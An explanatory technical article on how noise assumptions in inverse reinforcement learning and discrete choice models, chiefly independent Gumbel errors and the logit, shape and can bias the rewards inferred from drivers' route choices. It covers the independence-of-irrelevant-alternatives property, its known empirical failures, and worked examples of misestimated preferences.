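# Noise models in inverse reinforcement learning: what independent errors do to inferred preferences

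## How does inverse reinforcement learning get a reward from choices, and where does noise enter?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a record of someone's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, a rule that scores states and actions, and an algorithm searches for behaviour with a high total score. For many tasks nobody knows how to write the rule. Rawat and Rust (2026) give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its counterpart in econometrics. They also describe what they believe to be the largest published application, a Google Maps project that estimated drivers' route preferences from 110 million trips. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 2000, but economists had been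 estimating nearly the same models since the 1980s.

Nobody perfectly maximises a reward that an analyst can write down. The same driver, for example, takes different roads on different days. Every IRL method therefore assumes something, explicitly or not, about how choices depart from the reward. The usual assumption is that the errors are independent across options, which looks least plausible when options are similar, such as two routes over the same bridge.

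### A driver and her routes

Take a driver who travels from home, A, to work, B. IRL describes her situation as a Markov decision process. The state is the road segment she is on, an action is a turn onto the next segment, and a trajectory is a complete route. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built such a model of the roads around Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 segments and 900,000 transitions between them. They described each route ζ by 22 counts: miles of each type of road, miles at each speed and lane category, and the number of turns of each kind. These counts are the features f(ζ), and the reward of a route is linear in them:

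R(ζ) = θ · f(ζ)

IRL has to find the weights θ, which express how much the driver minds a mile of local road or a hard left turn.

Looking for weights that make the driver's routes optimal fails in two ways. First, setting all the weights to zero always works, because it makes every route optimal, but this is useless. Second, noisy data can rule out every non-trivial set of road costs, as Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019) point out in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*. If the driver takes the motorway on Monday and the river road on Tuesday, no fixed reward makes both routes best unless they tie exactly. The model therefore has to allow for error.

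### Random utility and the logit

Economists make that allowance with a random utility model. The utility of option i is the modelled reward plus an error,

Uᵢ = rᵢ + εᵢ

and the driver takes the option with the highest sum. The error εᵢ is whatever the modelled reward leaves out. She may know it perfectly well; the analyst does not, and so her choice looks random from outside. How random depends on the distribution of the errors.

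The standard choice is the Gumbel, or type I extreme-value, distribution. Its cumulative distribution function is F(x) = exp(−e^(−x)) and its density is e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)). If each route gets its own independent draw, the probability that the driver takes route i follows in four steps.

1. Fix the error of route i at some value x. Route i beats route j if εⱼ is below x + rᵢ − rⱼ, which has probability exp(−e^(−x) · e^(rⱼ − rᵢ)).
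2. Because the errors are independent, the probability that i beats all its rivals is the product of these terms. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product is exp(−e^(−x) · Σ e^(rⱼ − rᵢ)), with the sum over all j other than i.
3. Average over x, using the density above. The density contributes one more term, equal to e^(rᵢ − rᵢ) = 1, which completes the sum. Call the completed sum Sᵢ. The integral is now ∫ e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x) Sᵢ) dx.
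4. Substitute t = e^(−x). The integral becomes ∫ e^(−t Sᵢ) dt from zero to infinity, which is 1/Sᵢ.

Written out, this is the logit model:

P(i) = e^(rᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ)

Machine-learning papers call this formula softmax or the Boltzmann model. If the rewards of two routes differ by 1, the better route gets 73% of the trips; if they differ by 2, it gets 88%. The second step of the derivation used independence to write a joint probability as a product. Without independence, the sum does not form, so the formula does not follow.

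A companion result gives the expected utility of the best option, errors included, which matters when choices come in sequence. It equals log Σⱼ e^(rⱼ) plus the mean of the error, a constant that analysts usually set to zero by shifting the error distribution. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves both results together. The log-sum always exceeds the highest single reward, because a driver with several routes can take whichever has a favorable error that day.

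### The same formula from maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues derived the logit differently. They started from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's 2004 result that if the reward is linear in the features, any behaviour with the same average feature counts as the demonstrator's earns the same reward, whatever the weights θ are. An imitator can therefore match the demonstrator's reward without knowing θ. If the driver averages six miles of motorway and three left turns per trip, any distribution over routes with those averages earns the same reward under her own weights as her driving does.

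Many distributions have those averages, and some of them favour one route over another for no reason that the features supply. To choose among them Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy, due to the physicist Edwin Jaynes: take the distribution that meets the constraints and is otherwise as spread out as possible. Formally, maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃, where f̃ is the average of the observed counts, and to the probabilities summing to one. Attach a multiplier θ to the feature constraint and a multiplier η to the sum, and set the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero:

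−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + η = 0

Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) adds up the numerator over all routes. The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights. If θ · f(ζ) is the reward of a route, this is the logit with whole routes as the options, and no error term has appeared anywhere in the argument.

Fitting θ by maximum likelihood leads back to the same place. The average log-likelihood of the observed routes, and its gradient, are

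L(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ)

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

For each feature, the gradient of L is the observed average minus the average under the current weights. If the driver makes more left turns than the fitted distribution predicts, the weight on left turns goes up. L is concave, so following the gradient leads to a global maximum, where the two averages are equal, as the original constraint required.

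A short lemma in Kang shows why maximum entropy and independent Gumbel errors lead to the same choice model. Suppose someone picks a probability qᵢ for each option and receives the expected reward plus the entropy of q. The best q is the logit, and its value is log Σⱼ e^(rⱼ), which is also the expected maximum under mean-zero Gumbel errors. Someone who values being unpredictable therefore has the same choice probabilities as someone with hidden independent Gumbel errors. So an analyst who uses maximum-entropy IRL accepts the consequences of independent Gumbel noise, including the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio of two routes' probabilities does not depend on which other routes exist.

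Ziebart and colleagues first tested the method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They split the traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on 7,403 trips. The most likely route under the fitted weights shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a rule that picks the fastest route. The predicted route matched at least 90% of the driver's route on 53% of trips. These results support the method as a predictor of routes, but they do not establish that the fitted weights are the drivers' preferences.

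### Choosing one turn at a time

A driver decides at each junction, and the outcome sometimes depends on chance. The 2008 formula can then favor risky actions. Suppose she can take a road worth −2 for certain, or a ferry that is worth 0 if it leaves on time and −4 if it does not, with even odds. The expected rewards are equal. The 2008 approximation weights an action by the average of the exponentiated rewards that may follow it, which gives (e⁰ + e⁻⁴)/2 = 0.51 for the ferry and e⁻² = 0.14 for the road. It therefore predicts the ferry on 79% of trips. Rawat and Rust call this a risk-seeking bias and trace it to the entropy measure, which counts the randomness of the world together with the randomness of the driver. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) gave the formula an exact justification in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They showed that, among distributions over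 trajectories that match the features, it is the closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence to the one that the transition probabilities alone generate. That makes the derivation rigorous, but the formula still favors the ferry even though the driver cannot choose whether it runs on time.

Ziebart and two of his 2008 co-authors, Andrew Bagnell and Anind Dey, repaired this in 2010 with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of the actions:

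H = E[ −Σₜ βᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and β is a discount factor on later steps. Maximising causal entropy subject to feature matching is again a problem for Lagrange multipliers. In the derivation set out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an inner step finds the best policy for given weights, with a further multiplier at each state to make the action probabilities sum to one. The solution is a logit at every junction:

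π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

Q is the value of a turn, including whatever may follow it, and V is the log-sum of the Q values over the available turns. The ferry and the road have equal Q values, so each gets half the trips.

Econometricians know these equations as dynamic discrete choice, which John Rust developed in 1987 in a study of when to replace bus engines. In his model, the decision-maker receives r(s, a) plus a random shock for each action. She sees the current shocks but not the later ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected total payoff, including future steps. If the shocks are Gumbel and independent across actions and dates, the logit derivation applies at each step with Q in place of r. The expected value of arriving at a new junction is then the log-sum, which yields the recursion above. Kang proves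 that, with unit-scale, mean-zero shocks and an entropy weight of one, the same reward gives the same Q, policy and distribution over trajectories in Rust's model and in maximum causal entropy IRL. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, show that the estimation procedures also coincide. For a reward linear in features, the gradient of the likelihood in both is observed features minus expected features.

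Transport researchers reached the same model when they sought to avoid listing routes. In their recursive logit, the driver chooses link by link. *Global path preference and local response* (2023) notes that the model covers every feasible path without enumerating them. On a fixed road network the computation is light, because with z(s) = exp(V(s)) and no discounting, the recursion becomes z(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s, a)) z(s′), a system of linear equations with z = 1 at the destination. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) names solving this system directly as a key difference from maximum-entropy IRL, which finds the same quantities by iteration. On networks with loops, both methods need weights that keep the sum over all paths finite, including paths that circle many times.

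### Why shared links do not change the formula

Two routes that begin on the same road share the shock on that road. One might expect their errors to be correlated and the route probabilities to depart from the logit. With a fixed network, no discounting and one noise scale everywhere, they do not. Take the logarithm of the policy and substitute for Q:

log π(aₜ | sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

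The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its turns, so its logarithm is the sum of these terms. Every intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. What remains is

log P(ζ) = R(ζ) − V(A)

since V is zero at the destination. V(A) is the same for every route from A, so the route probabilities are proportional to exp(R(ζ)): a logit over whole paths.

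In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three routes of equal reward R lead from A to B. One is direct, and the other two share a first stretch, with reward c, before they fork. The value at the fork is V = log(2e^(R − c)) = R − c + log 2, so taking the shared stretch is worth c + V = R + log 2, while the direct route is worth R. The driver therefore takes the shared stretch with probability 2/3 and then chooses evenly between its two branches, so each route has probability 1/3. The extra log 2 comes from the new draw of errors at the fork.

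The result depends on when the driver learns the shocks. Zimmermann and Frejinger describe the underlying problem as one in which the driver learns the cost of each outgoing road on reaching the junction. If she instead knew every shock before leaving home and picked the route with the best total, the two forking routes would share part of their error from the start, and the direct road would get about 38% of the trips instead of a third. The result also depends on the other conditions. With discounting, V(sₜ₊₁) is multiplied by β and no longer cancels. With random transitions, the expected V in one term does not match the V of the junction she actually reaches in the next. If the noise has a different scale at different junctions, each term is divided by a different number.

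### What the choices leave open

The level and scale of the reward are arbitrary in the logit model. Adding 5 to the reward of every route leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the errors have scale σ, the probabilities depend only on r/σ, so a driver with weights and errors twice as large chooses each route with the same probability. Analysts set σ to 1 and read the weights in units of noise. This doesn't change the ratios of weights, so Ziebart and colleagues could express penalties in seconds by fixing motorway driving at 65 miles per hour, and they found a penalty of 1.4 seconds for each additional road segment. Comparisons between people are less safe because an erratic driver gets smaller weights on everything than a steady one with the same preferences.

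The level of the reward can matter in a sequence of choices. When routes have different numbers of links, adding a constant to every link's reward favours routes with more links or routes with fewer, depending on its sign. For the same reason, a non-zero mean in the per-link shocks would shift the estimated reward of each link.

Sequential choices add another ambiguity, because different rewards can yield the same policy. Suppose the driver gets a bonus for entering a district and loses the same amount when she leaves it. The ranking of routes from A to B stays the same, so no record of routes can reveal the scheme. More generally, Rawat and Rust state that for any function h of the state, the reward r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s) yields the same policy as r. An extreme member of this family is the reward log π(a | s), which fits any behaviour perfectly but explains none of it. These rewards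 no longer all yield the same policy when the transitions change, for instance when roadworks send the same turn onto a different street. Restricting the reward to a few known features can remove the ambiguity. The other common remedy is to fix the reward of one action in every state in advance. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, observe that economists need this strong assumption because they want an exact reward to predict responses to new policies, while IRL researchers have mostly been content with a set of rewards compatible with the data.

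### A mistake or an unseen taste

The error term may represent a mistake, such as the driver misjudging the traffic, missing her turn or not thinking. Ziebart and colleagues had mistakes in mind when they described demonstrations as noisy and imperfect. The term may instead represent a taste that the analyst cannot see. For example, the driver wanted to pass the bakery, which made her route the best one. According to Rawat and Rust, people in dynamic discrete choice models always take their best action, and the entropy term equals the expected value of the reward components that only the person choosing observes. Rawat and Rust interpret the entropy in IRL as a direct preference for randomising, which they doubt anybody has.

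For the models in this equivalence, the two readings cannot be told apart from choices; Kang calls the two formulations "statistically indistinguishable". One version of the mistake reading does make a different prediction. If the driver errs at each junction but plans as though she will never err again, her turns follow a logit in the ordinary optimal values, without the log-sum. In the three-route example, she takes the direct road half the time and each forking route a quarter of the time. Bayesian IRL, an earlier method, makes this assumption. On the Pittsburgh data it did somewhat worse than Ziebart and colleagues' model, matching 77.3% of route distance against 78.8%. The gap in the average log-probability of the drivers' routes was wider, at −7.91 against −6.85, but part of it may arise because Ziebart and colleagues fitted their own model over a restricted class of reasonably good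 routes.

Which reward is worth recovering depends on whether the errors are tastes or mistakes. Suppose the city opens a second road to the driver's work, with a modelled reward 1 lower than the first, and she takes it on 27% of her trips. If the errors are tastes, she uses the new road on the days when it suits her, and her gain by the log-sum formula is log(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.31 per trip. If they are mistakes, she loses 1 each time she takes it, an average loss of 0.27 per trip. The new road therefore helps her in one case and harms her in the other, although the data and the fitted weights are identical. If the errors are mistakes, a route planner should recover r and always recommend the road with the highest r. If they are tastes, the reward that matters is r + ε, and that planner would override choices she made for good reasons it has no record of.

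On either reading, routes can share part of their error. A driver who dreads a certain bridge has an unseen reason to avoid every route that crosses it, and a driver who wrongly believes the bridge is jammed makes the same mistake about all of those routes. The dread or false belief is there before the first turn, so it is not a new, separate error at each junction. The errors of the bridge routes are then correlated, and the product in the second step of the logit derivation no longer gives the right probability.

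## What does independent noise imply when options are alike, and do people choose that way?

Divide the logit probability of one option by that of another, and the sum in the denominator cancels:

P(i) / P(j) = e^(rᵢ) / e^(rⱼ) = e^(rᵢ − rⱼ)

The ratio of the probabilities of choosing two options depends only on their rewards, so it is the same whether the menu has two options or two hundred. This is why the logit obeys independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If a driver takes the motorway twice as often as the river road, that ratio stays the same in the model when the city opens a third route, whatever that route is like.

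The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same property in the 1950s without mentioning errors at all. His choice axiom concerns a menu A and a smaller menu B contained in it. Write P(i | A) for the probability of choosing i from A, and P(B | A) for the probability that the choice from A falls somewhere in B. For every option i in B, the axiom requires

P(i | A) = P(i | B) · P(B | A)

The axiom requires the probability of picking a particular motorway from all the routes to equal the probability of picking any motorway from all the routes, multiplied by the probability of picking that one from a menu of motorways alone. IIA follows from the case where the subset B contains just i and j. Dividing the axiom's equation for i by its equation for j cancels P(B | A), the probability that the choice from the full menu A falls in B, so the odds of i against j are the same in the full menu as in the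 pair.

*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) restates Luce's theorem that IIA also implies the logit. If every option has some chance of being chosen over every other, IIA holds only when the choice probabilities have the logit form for some set of rewards. One can construct those rewards by taking the log odds of choosing each option over a fixed option c. An analyst must therefore keep both IIA and the logit or drop both.

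Making the chooser less noisy does not help, because when several of the best options tie, a nearly perfect chooser still divides her choices among them in proportions that obey IIA. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that when some options can have zero probability, a chooser who satisfies the axiom keeps the options that are best under a fixed preference, then chooses among these by a logit. A random utility model with Gumbel errors approaches this rule as the noise shrinks to zero.

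### Debreu's records and the two buses

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to the axiom in 1960 with an example about records, quoted in *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2019). A listener can choose a recording of the Debussy quartet or either of two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony, by the same orchestra under different conductors. Offered the Debussy and one Beethoven, he takes the Debussy with probability 3/5, whichever Beethoven it is. Offered the two Beethovens, he takes each with probability 1/2. When all three are available, the axiom keeps the odds of Debussy against each Beethoven at 3 to 2, so the probabilities are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 2 and he takes the Debussy with probability 3/7. He therefore chooses Beethoven more often than not, even though he prefers the Debussy to either Beethoven when offered just the two. One would expect him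 to keep choosing Debussy with probability 3/5 and to take each Beethoven with probability 1/5.

A logit fits all the pairwise choices of Debreu's listener perfectly and goes wrong only when he chooses among all three records. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* describes a condition called the product rule, under which multiplying the probabilities around a cycle of options must give the same result in both directions. The listener's pairwise choices satisfy it, since each direction gives 3/5 × 1/2 × 2/5 = 0.12.

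In the better-known version, a commuter drives half the time and takes a blue bus the other half. The bus company then adds a red bus, identical except for its paint. The logit model now assigns each option a probability of 1/3. But if the commuter doesn't care about paint, the probabilities should be 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), which uses a train instead of a car, states the problem in terms of odds. Adding a second bus should raise the odds of choosing the train over either bus, from 1:1 to 2:1 with the numbers above, but under IIA those odds can't change.

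More copies make the error larger. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) considers a choice between a train and any number of cloned buses, and notes that under IIA each clone takes probability away from the train. With nine buses and equal rewards, the train's probability falls to 10%. Road networks contain many near-copies like these. If a driver can take the motorway or any of ten almost identical routes through side streets, and all eleven routes have the same reward, the logit predicts that she will take the motorway on one trip in eleven.

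Betancourt (2026) also reverses the bus example in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, starting from the sensible shares of 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus and then removing the red bus. IIA keeps the car's share at twice the blue bus's, so the car rises to 2/3 and the blue bus to 1/3. Two out of three red-bus trips become car trips, even though an identical bus still stops at the same place. Betancourt adds that the logit's prediction can be right if the second bus shortens the wait or frees up seats, because then it does offer something new to people who drive. One of his remedies is to leave out options that are not distinct enough from the others. That works for two buses, but routes that share six miles out of ten would have to be counted as either one option or two, and neither is quite accurate.

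Three options with equal rewards and independent errors from any common distribution are each chosen 1/3 of the time, so replacing the Gumbel with a normal distribution doesn't change the result. Letting the buses share their errors does. Suppose that whatever makes the blue bus attractive on a given morning, such as rain or a heavy bag, makes the red bus equally attractive. The buses then tie every day, so the commuter compares the car with one bus utility instead of the better of two, and takes the car half the time. With independent Gumbel errors, the commuter gets two draws for the bus, and having both buses is worth log 2 more than having one. This is the same bonus that appeared at the fork in the three-route example.

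### Who loses share to a new option

Because IIA preserves every ratio among the old options, a new option must reduce each of their shares by the same fraction. Economists call this proportional substitution. *Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation*, a manual page for the statistical software Stata, gives the example of a commuter who drives with probability 2/3 and walks with probability 1/3. If a bus line opens and the commuter takes it with probability 1/4, the probability of driving falls to 1/2 and that of walking to 1/4, each a quarter lower than before.

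Improving an existing option has the same effect. The logarithm of P(j) is rⱼ − log Σ e^r. Its derivative with respect to the reward of another option k is −P(k), which does not depend on j. A slightly faster bus therefore reduces walking trips, driving trips and trips on a rival bus on the same street by the same percentage.

This matters whenever someone uses a fitted reward to predict behaviour after a change. Suppose a driver crosses a river by a bridge and takes the riverside exit on 40% of trips, uses the same bridge but takes the hill exit on another 40%, and uses a tunnel on the remaining 20%. If the riverside exit closes, the logit model predicts that the tunnel's share will rise from 20% to 33%. But if she uses the bridge mainly because tunnels frighten her, nearly all the riverside trips will move to the hill exit, and the tunnel's share will stay close to 20%.

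### Shared features the reward can absorb, and those it cannot

Two options can have a great deal in common without causing any trouble for the logit. As Stata puts the issue, the plausibility of IIA depends on whether the errors are independent across the options. To see which kinds of likeness matter, write the utility of a route as

Uᵢ = rᵢ + b·xᵢ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if the route crosses the bridge and 0 otherwise, b is what crossing the bridge is worth to the driver, and the εᵢ are independent. If the analyst records x, and b is the same on every trip, then b is one more reward weight. It raises or lowers all the bridge routes together and leaves the remaining errors independent. A toll that bothers the driver equally every day fits this description.

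Now let b vary from trip to trip, with mean b̄ and variance s². A reward that includes the bridge can account for b̄ but not for the deviation b − b̄. That deviation enters the utility of every bridge route, so the errors of any two bridge routes have covariance s². If the analyst never recorded the bridge, the errors still share this deviation, and the reward may miss b̄ as well. Adding features to the reward therefore removes correlation only to the extent that the driver's taste for those features is steady.

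Differences between people can also make pooled data violate IIA. Suppose half of all commuters choose the car over the blue bus 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, so each option has half the market. Each commuter obeys IIA. When the red bus arrives, the car's share falls to 9/11 in the first group and 1/19 in the second, which averages to 44%. A logit fitted to the pooled shares predicts 33%. Betancourt makes a similar point about averaging over uncertain parameters, where every setting of a model can satisfy IIA while the averaged probabilities typically do not. A violation in aggregate data is therefore weak evidence about any single person's choices, but it does show that one logit with one set of weights doesn't describe the group correctly.

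### What people do when the menu changes

Luce didn't expect the axiom to survive every test. According to Decision Science News, he proposed it as a deliberately simple theory with surprising consequences, so that a failure would show which assumption needed repair. Kruis and colleagues list the three best-known failures as the similarity, compromise and attraction effects. These effects have different implications for fixing the noise model.

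Debreu described the similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles. His example was a thought experiment, but Kruis and colleagues report that comparable experiments have since confirmed his intuition. In 1972, Amos Tversky proposed an explanation called elimination by aspects, in which the chooser picks an aspect, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats until one is left. If Debreu's listener chooses a composer first and then a conductor, his choice probabilities are exactly 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Correlated errors produce the same shares by making his estimates of the two Beethoven options rise and fall together.

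The compromise effect is harder to model. In an example from Tversky and Itamar Simonson, one group chose between a cheap, low-quality camera and a mid-priced one of medium quality, and split evenly. A second group could also choose an expensive, high-quality camera. About half of them still chose the middle one, and the rest were divided between the other two. Adding the expensive camera therefore reduced the share of the cheap camera, which it resembled least, and left the middle camera's share almost unchanged. A random utility model can reproduce these rounded figures, but only if the buyers who switched to the expensive camera oddly rank the cheap one second and the middle one last. Correlated errors would have to link the cheap and expensive cameras, even though they are the least alike. If the middle camera's share had risen even slightly above half, no random utility model could reproduce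 the result.

That limit comes from a property called regularity, which means that adding an option cannot raise the probability of choosing an existing one. In a random utility model, option i is chosen only if it beats every rival, and any draw of the errors in which i beats a larger set of rivals is also one in which it beats the smaller set. Regularity therefore holds for any distribution of the errors, correlated or not, as long as the utilities of the old options do not depend on what else is on the menu.

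People break regularity in the attraction effect. Simonson and Tversky offered one group a choice between six dollars and a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. A second group had the same choice plus a less attractive pen. Only 2% chose the inferior pen, but the nice pen's share rose to 46%, and the money's share fell from 64% to 52%. The groups were made up of different people, so the comparison assumes that they had similar tastes. If they did, the inferior pen changed how people valued the nice one, and representing that would require a reward that depends on the menu rather than a better error distribution.

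Kruis and colleagues can reproduce all three effects with a model from the physics of magnets, in which options inhibit or support one another and the person stops as soon as only one option remains. If the process continued to equilibrium, the choices would follow a logit. They acknowledge that they chose the links between options to produce the desired percentages, and that several sets of links would work. Their result is evidence that one mechanism could produce all three effects, but not that this mechanism actually produces them in people.

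People also seem to violate other assumptions behind the logit. Breitmoser (2018), in *The axiomatic foundation of logit*, derives the formula from IIA and three other conditions: adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing, relabelling the options changes nothing, and the odds between two options do not depend on the utility of a third. He reviews the behavioural evidence and concludes that choices in typical experiments seem to violate the last two. For instance, the order in which a screen lists the options can affect what people pick, and correlated errors would be the wrong explanation for that.

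### A different condition with the same name

In social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, "independence of irrelevant alternatives" means something else. It requires that the group's choice between two options depend only on how each member ranks those two against each other. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people in which this requirement fails. Three prefer blue to red and two prefer red to blue, so blue wins. When green is added, the three rank the colours blue, red, green, and the two rank them red, green, blue. Under the Borda count, which here awards two points for a first place and one for a second, red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red now wins even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

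This example involves no noise, and each individual is consistent. Luce's condition concerns how one set of choice probabilities changes with the menu, while the voting condition concerns the rule that combines several rankings into one. A method can satisfy Luce's condition and violate the voting one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue, from an earlier theorem, that a logit reward fitted to a group's pairwise comparisons ranks options as the Borda count does, and the Borda count violates the voting condition. Luce himself obscured the distinction by calling his axiom a probabilistic version of Kenneth Arrow's principle. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that the comparison is justified, but for Arrow's condition on a single person's choices, under which adding an inferior option should not change what that person picks.

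### Why a logit can predict well anyway

People have used the logit successfully despite these problems. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend it by citing its successful use in explaining bets, attention to advertisements and decisions in the brain. (They also write that the model violates IIA, but it obeys IIA, and the problem is that people often don't.) However, on records of Wikispeedia, a game in which players navigate between Wikipedia pages by clicking links, they predicted players' goals much more accurately when they replaced the standard version with one in which people choose among whole sub-plans as well as single clicks.

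A better defence is that the more of a driver's reasons the reward's features capture, the less the errors of different routes have in common. With enough detail about tolls, scenery, lighting and traffic, the errors might be close to independent. Ziebart and colleagues' features predicted taxi routes fairly well, but none of them identified a particular bridge, so a driver's dread of one would still have ended up in the errors of every route that crossed it.

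A logit can also easily make good predictions on a familiar menu. If every option has its own constant in the reward, the model can match any set of shares exactly, including 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for the car and the two buses. To match those shares, it has to make each bus worse than the car by log 2, even though the commuter was indifferent between car and bus when there was only one bus. Betancourt points out that one cannot infer how people substitute between options from their choices on a single menu. The taxi trips had many origins and destinations, so their menus varied, but the reported scores measure how closely predicted routes matched actual ones, not what drivers did when a road closed.

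## How does the wrong noise model change the inferred reward?

Maximum likelihood returns an answer even when no setting of the weights describes how people choose. Write p(i) for the true probability of option i, and P(i; θ) for the model's probability under weights θ. As the number of observed choices grows, the average log-likelihood approaches

Σ p(i) log P(i; θ) = −H(p) − D(p ‖ P)

Here H(p) is the entropy of the true choices and D(p ‖ P) = Σ p(i) log[p(i) / P(i; θ)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The entropy does not depend on θ, so the best-fitting weights minimize the divergence. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) gives conditions under which the estimates converge to these weights. The divergence compares choice probabilities, so a small value does not guarantee that the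 fitted reward is close to the true one.

In maximum-entropy IRL, weights fitted under the wrong noise model still reproduce the observed average features, because this match holds at the optimum whatever process generated the observations. If a driver's errors are strongly correlated, the fitted distribution over routes still has her average motorway mileage and number of left turns. By Abbeel and Ng's argument, it also earns the same modelled reward as her own driving under her true weights. An imitator on the same roads therefore loses no modelled reward by assuming the wrong noise, even though the inferred weights can be badly wrong.

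### One route against several near-copies

Suppose a driver can take the motorway, A, or any of m side-street routes, each called B, that differ only in which parallel street they follow. Let the reward of A be 0 and the reward of each B be Δ, which is positive if she prefers the side streets. Her choices follow a nested logit model, in which the dissimilarity parameter λ sets how strongly the errors of similar options correlate. The errors are independent when λ = 1 and almost identical when λ is near 0. She then chooses between the motorway and the side streets as if the side streets were a single option with reward Δ + λ log m. The log-sum bonus for having m options is log m when λ = 1, but almost 0 when λ is near 0, because all the side streets then appeal to her on the same days.

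The probability that she takes the motorway is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(Δ + λ log m))

and each side street gets an equal share of the rest, P(B) = (1 − P(A)) / m. An analyst who fits a logit reads the reward gap off the ratio of these probabilities:

r̂(A) − r̂(B) = log[P(A) / P(B)] = (1 − λ) log m − Δ

The true gap is −Δ, so the logit overestimates the motorway's reward relative to each side street by (1 − λ) log m. If Δ lies between 0 and (1 − λ) log m, the driver prefers each side street to the motorway, but the analyst concludes the opposite.

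Take three side streets, λ near 0 and Δ = 0. The driver is indifferent, so she takes the motorway on half her trips and each side street on a sixth of them. The logit puts the motorway ahead by log 3, or 1.10. If the city then closes two of the side streets, the fitted reward predicts that she will take the motorway on 75% of trips, but she takes it on 50%. The error grows with the number of near-copies and with the correlation between them. With Δ = 0, the true figure in the last column is always 50%:

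| Side streets (m) | λ | False advantage of the motorway | Predicted motorway share against one side street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 59% |
| 2 | near 0 | 0.69 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 63% |
| 3 | near 0 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 10 | near 0 | 2.30 | 91% |

Moderate correlation is enough to reverse the inferred preference. With three side streets, λ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.3, the driver takes the motorway on 30% of trips and each side street on 23%. The fitted logit therefore gives the motorway a reward 0.25 higher than that of each side street. If she could choose only between the motorway and one side street, she would take the side street 57% of the time, but the fitted reward predicts 44%.

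Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that maximum-entropy IRL has the same problem with whole routes. Their network, like Ziebart and colleagues' three-route example, has two routes that overlap. Mai and colleagues expect a traveller to treat these two routes as one when the stretches where they differ shrink to nothing, as the commuter treats the two buses, but the model still gives each of the three routes a third of the trips.

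A user study gives a rough idea of how large the effect is in people. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked one group to choose between a route to the left of an obstacle and an equally long route to its right, and 47.5% went left. A second group had three similar routes on the right, and 41% went left. A logit fitted to the second group alone gives the left route a reward 0.73 higher than the average right route, although the first group slightly preferred the right. A nested logit fits both groups with λ at about 0.24, but this estimate is imprecise because each group had only about 40 people. Bobu and colleagues report that the 41% differs significantly from the 23% that the logit predicts, but their test treats the 23% as exact, although it was estimated from the first group's choices. The difference falls just short of the usual 5% threshold when the test allows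 for sampling error in both groups.

### Why small differences between similar options look large

Suppose that one of two side-street routes has an extra traffic light, which lowers the driver's reward by 0.2. In the nested logit, the odds of choosing option i over option j in the same group are e^((rᵢ − rⱼ)/λ), so a logit fit multiplies the difference in their rewards by 1/λ. With λ = 0.25, the driver takes the better route on 69% of her side-street trips, and the analyst infers that the light lowers her reward by 0.8.

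The inflation occurs because the shared error cancels. Whatever makes side streets attractive on a given morning applies to both routes, which leaves little noise to obscure the effect of the traffic light. Because the analyst has fixed the noise at its usual scale, they interpret a consistent choice as a strong preference. The inflated weight correctly predicts how the driver chooses between these two routes, but not between the motorway and a side street. If the driver is indifferent between the motorway and a side street, and the city puts an identical light on the motorway ramp, the motorway's share falls from 50% to 45%, but the inflated weight predicts a fall to 31%.

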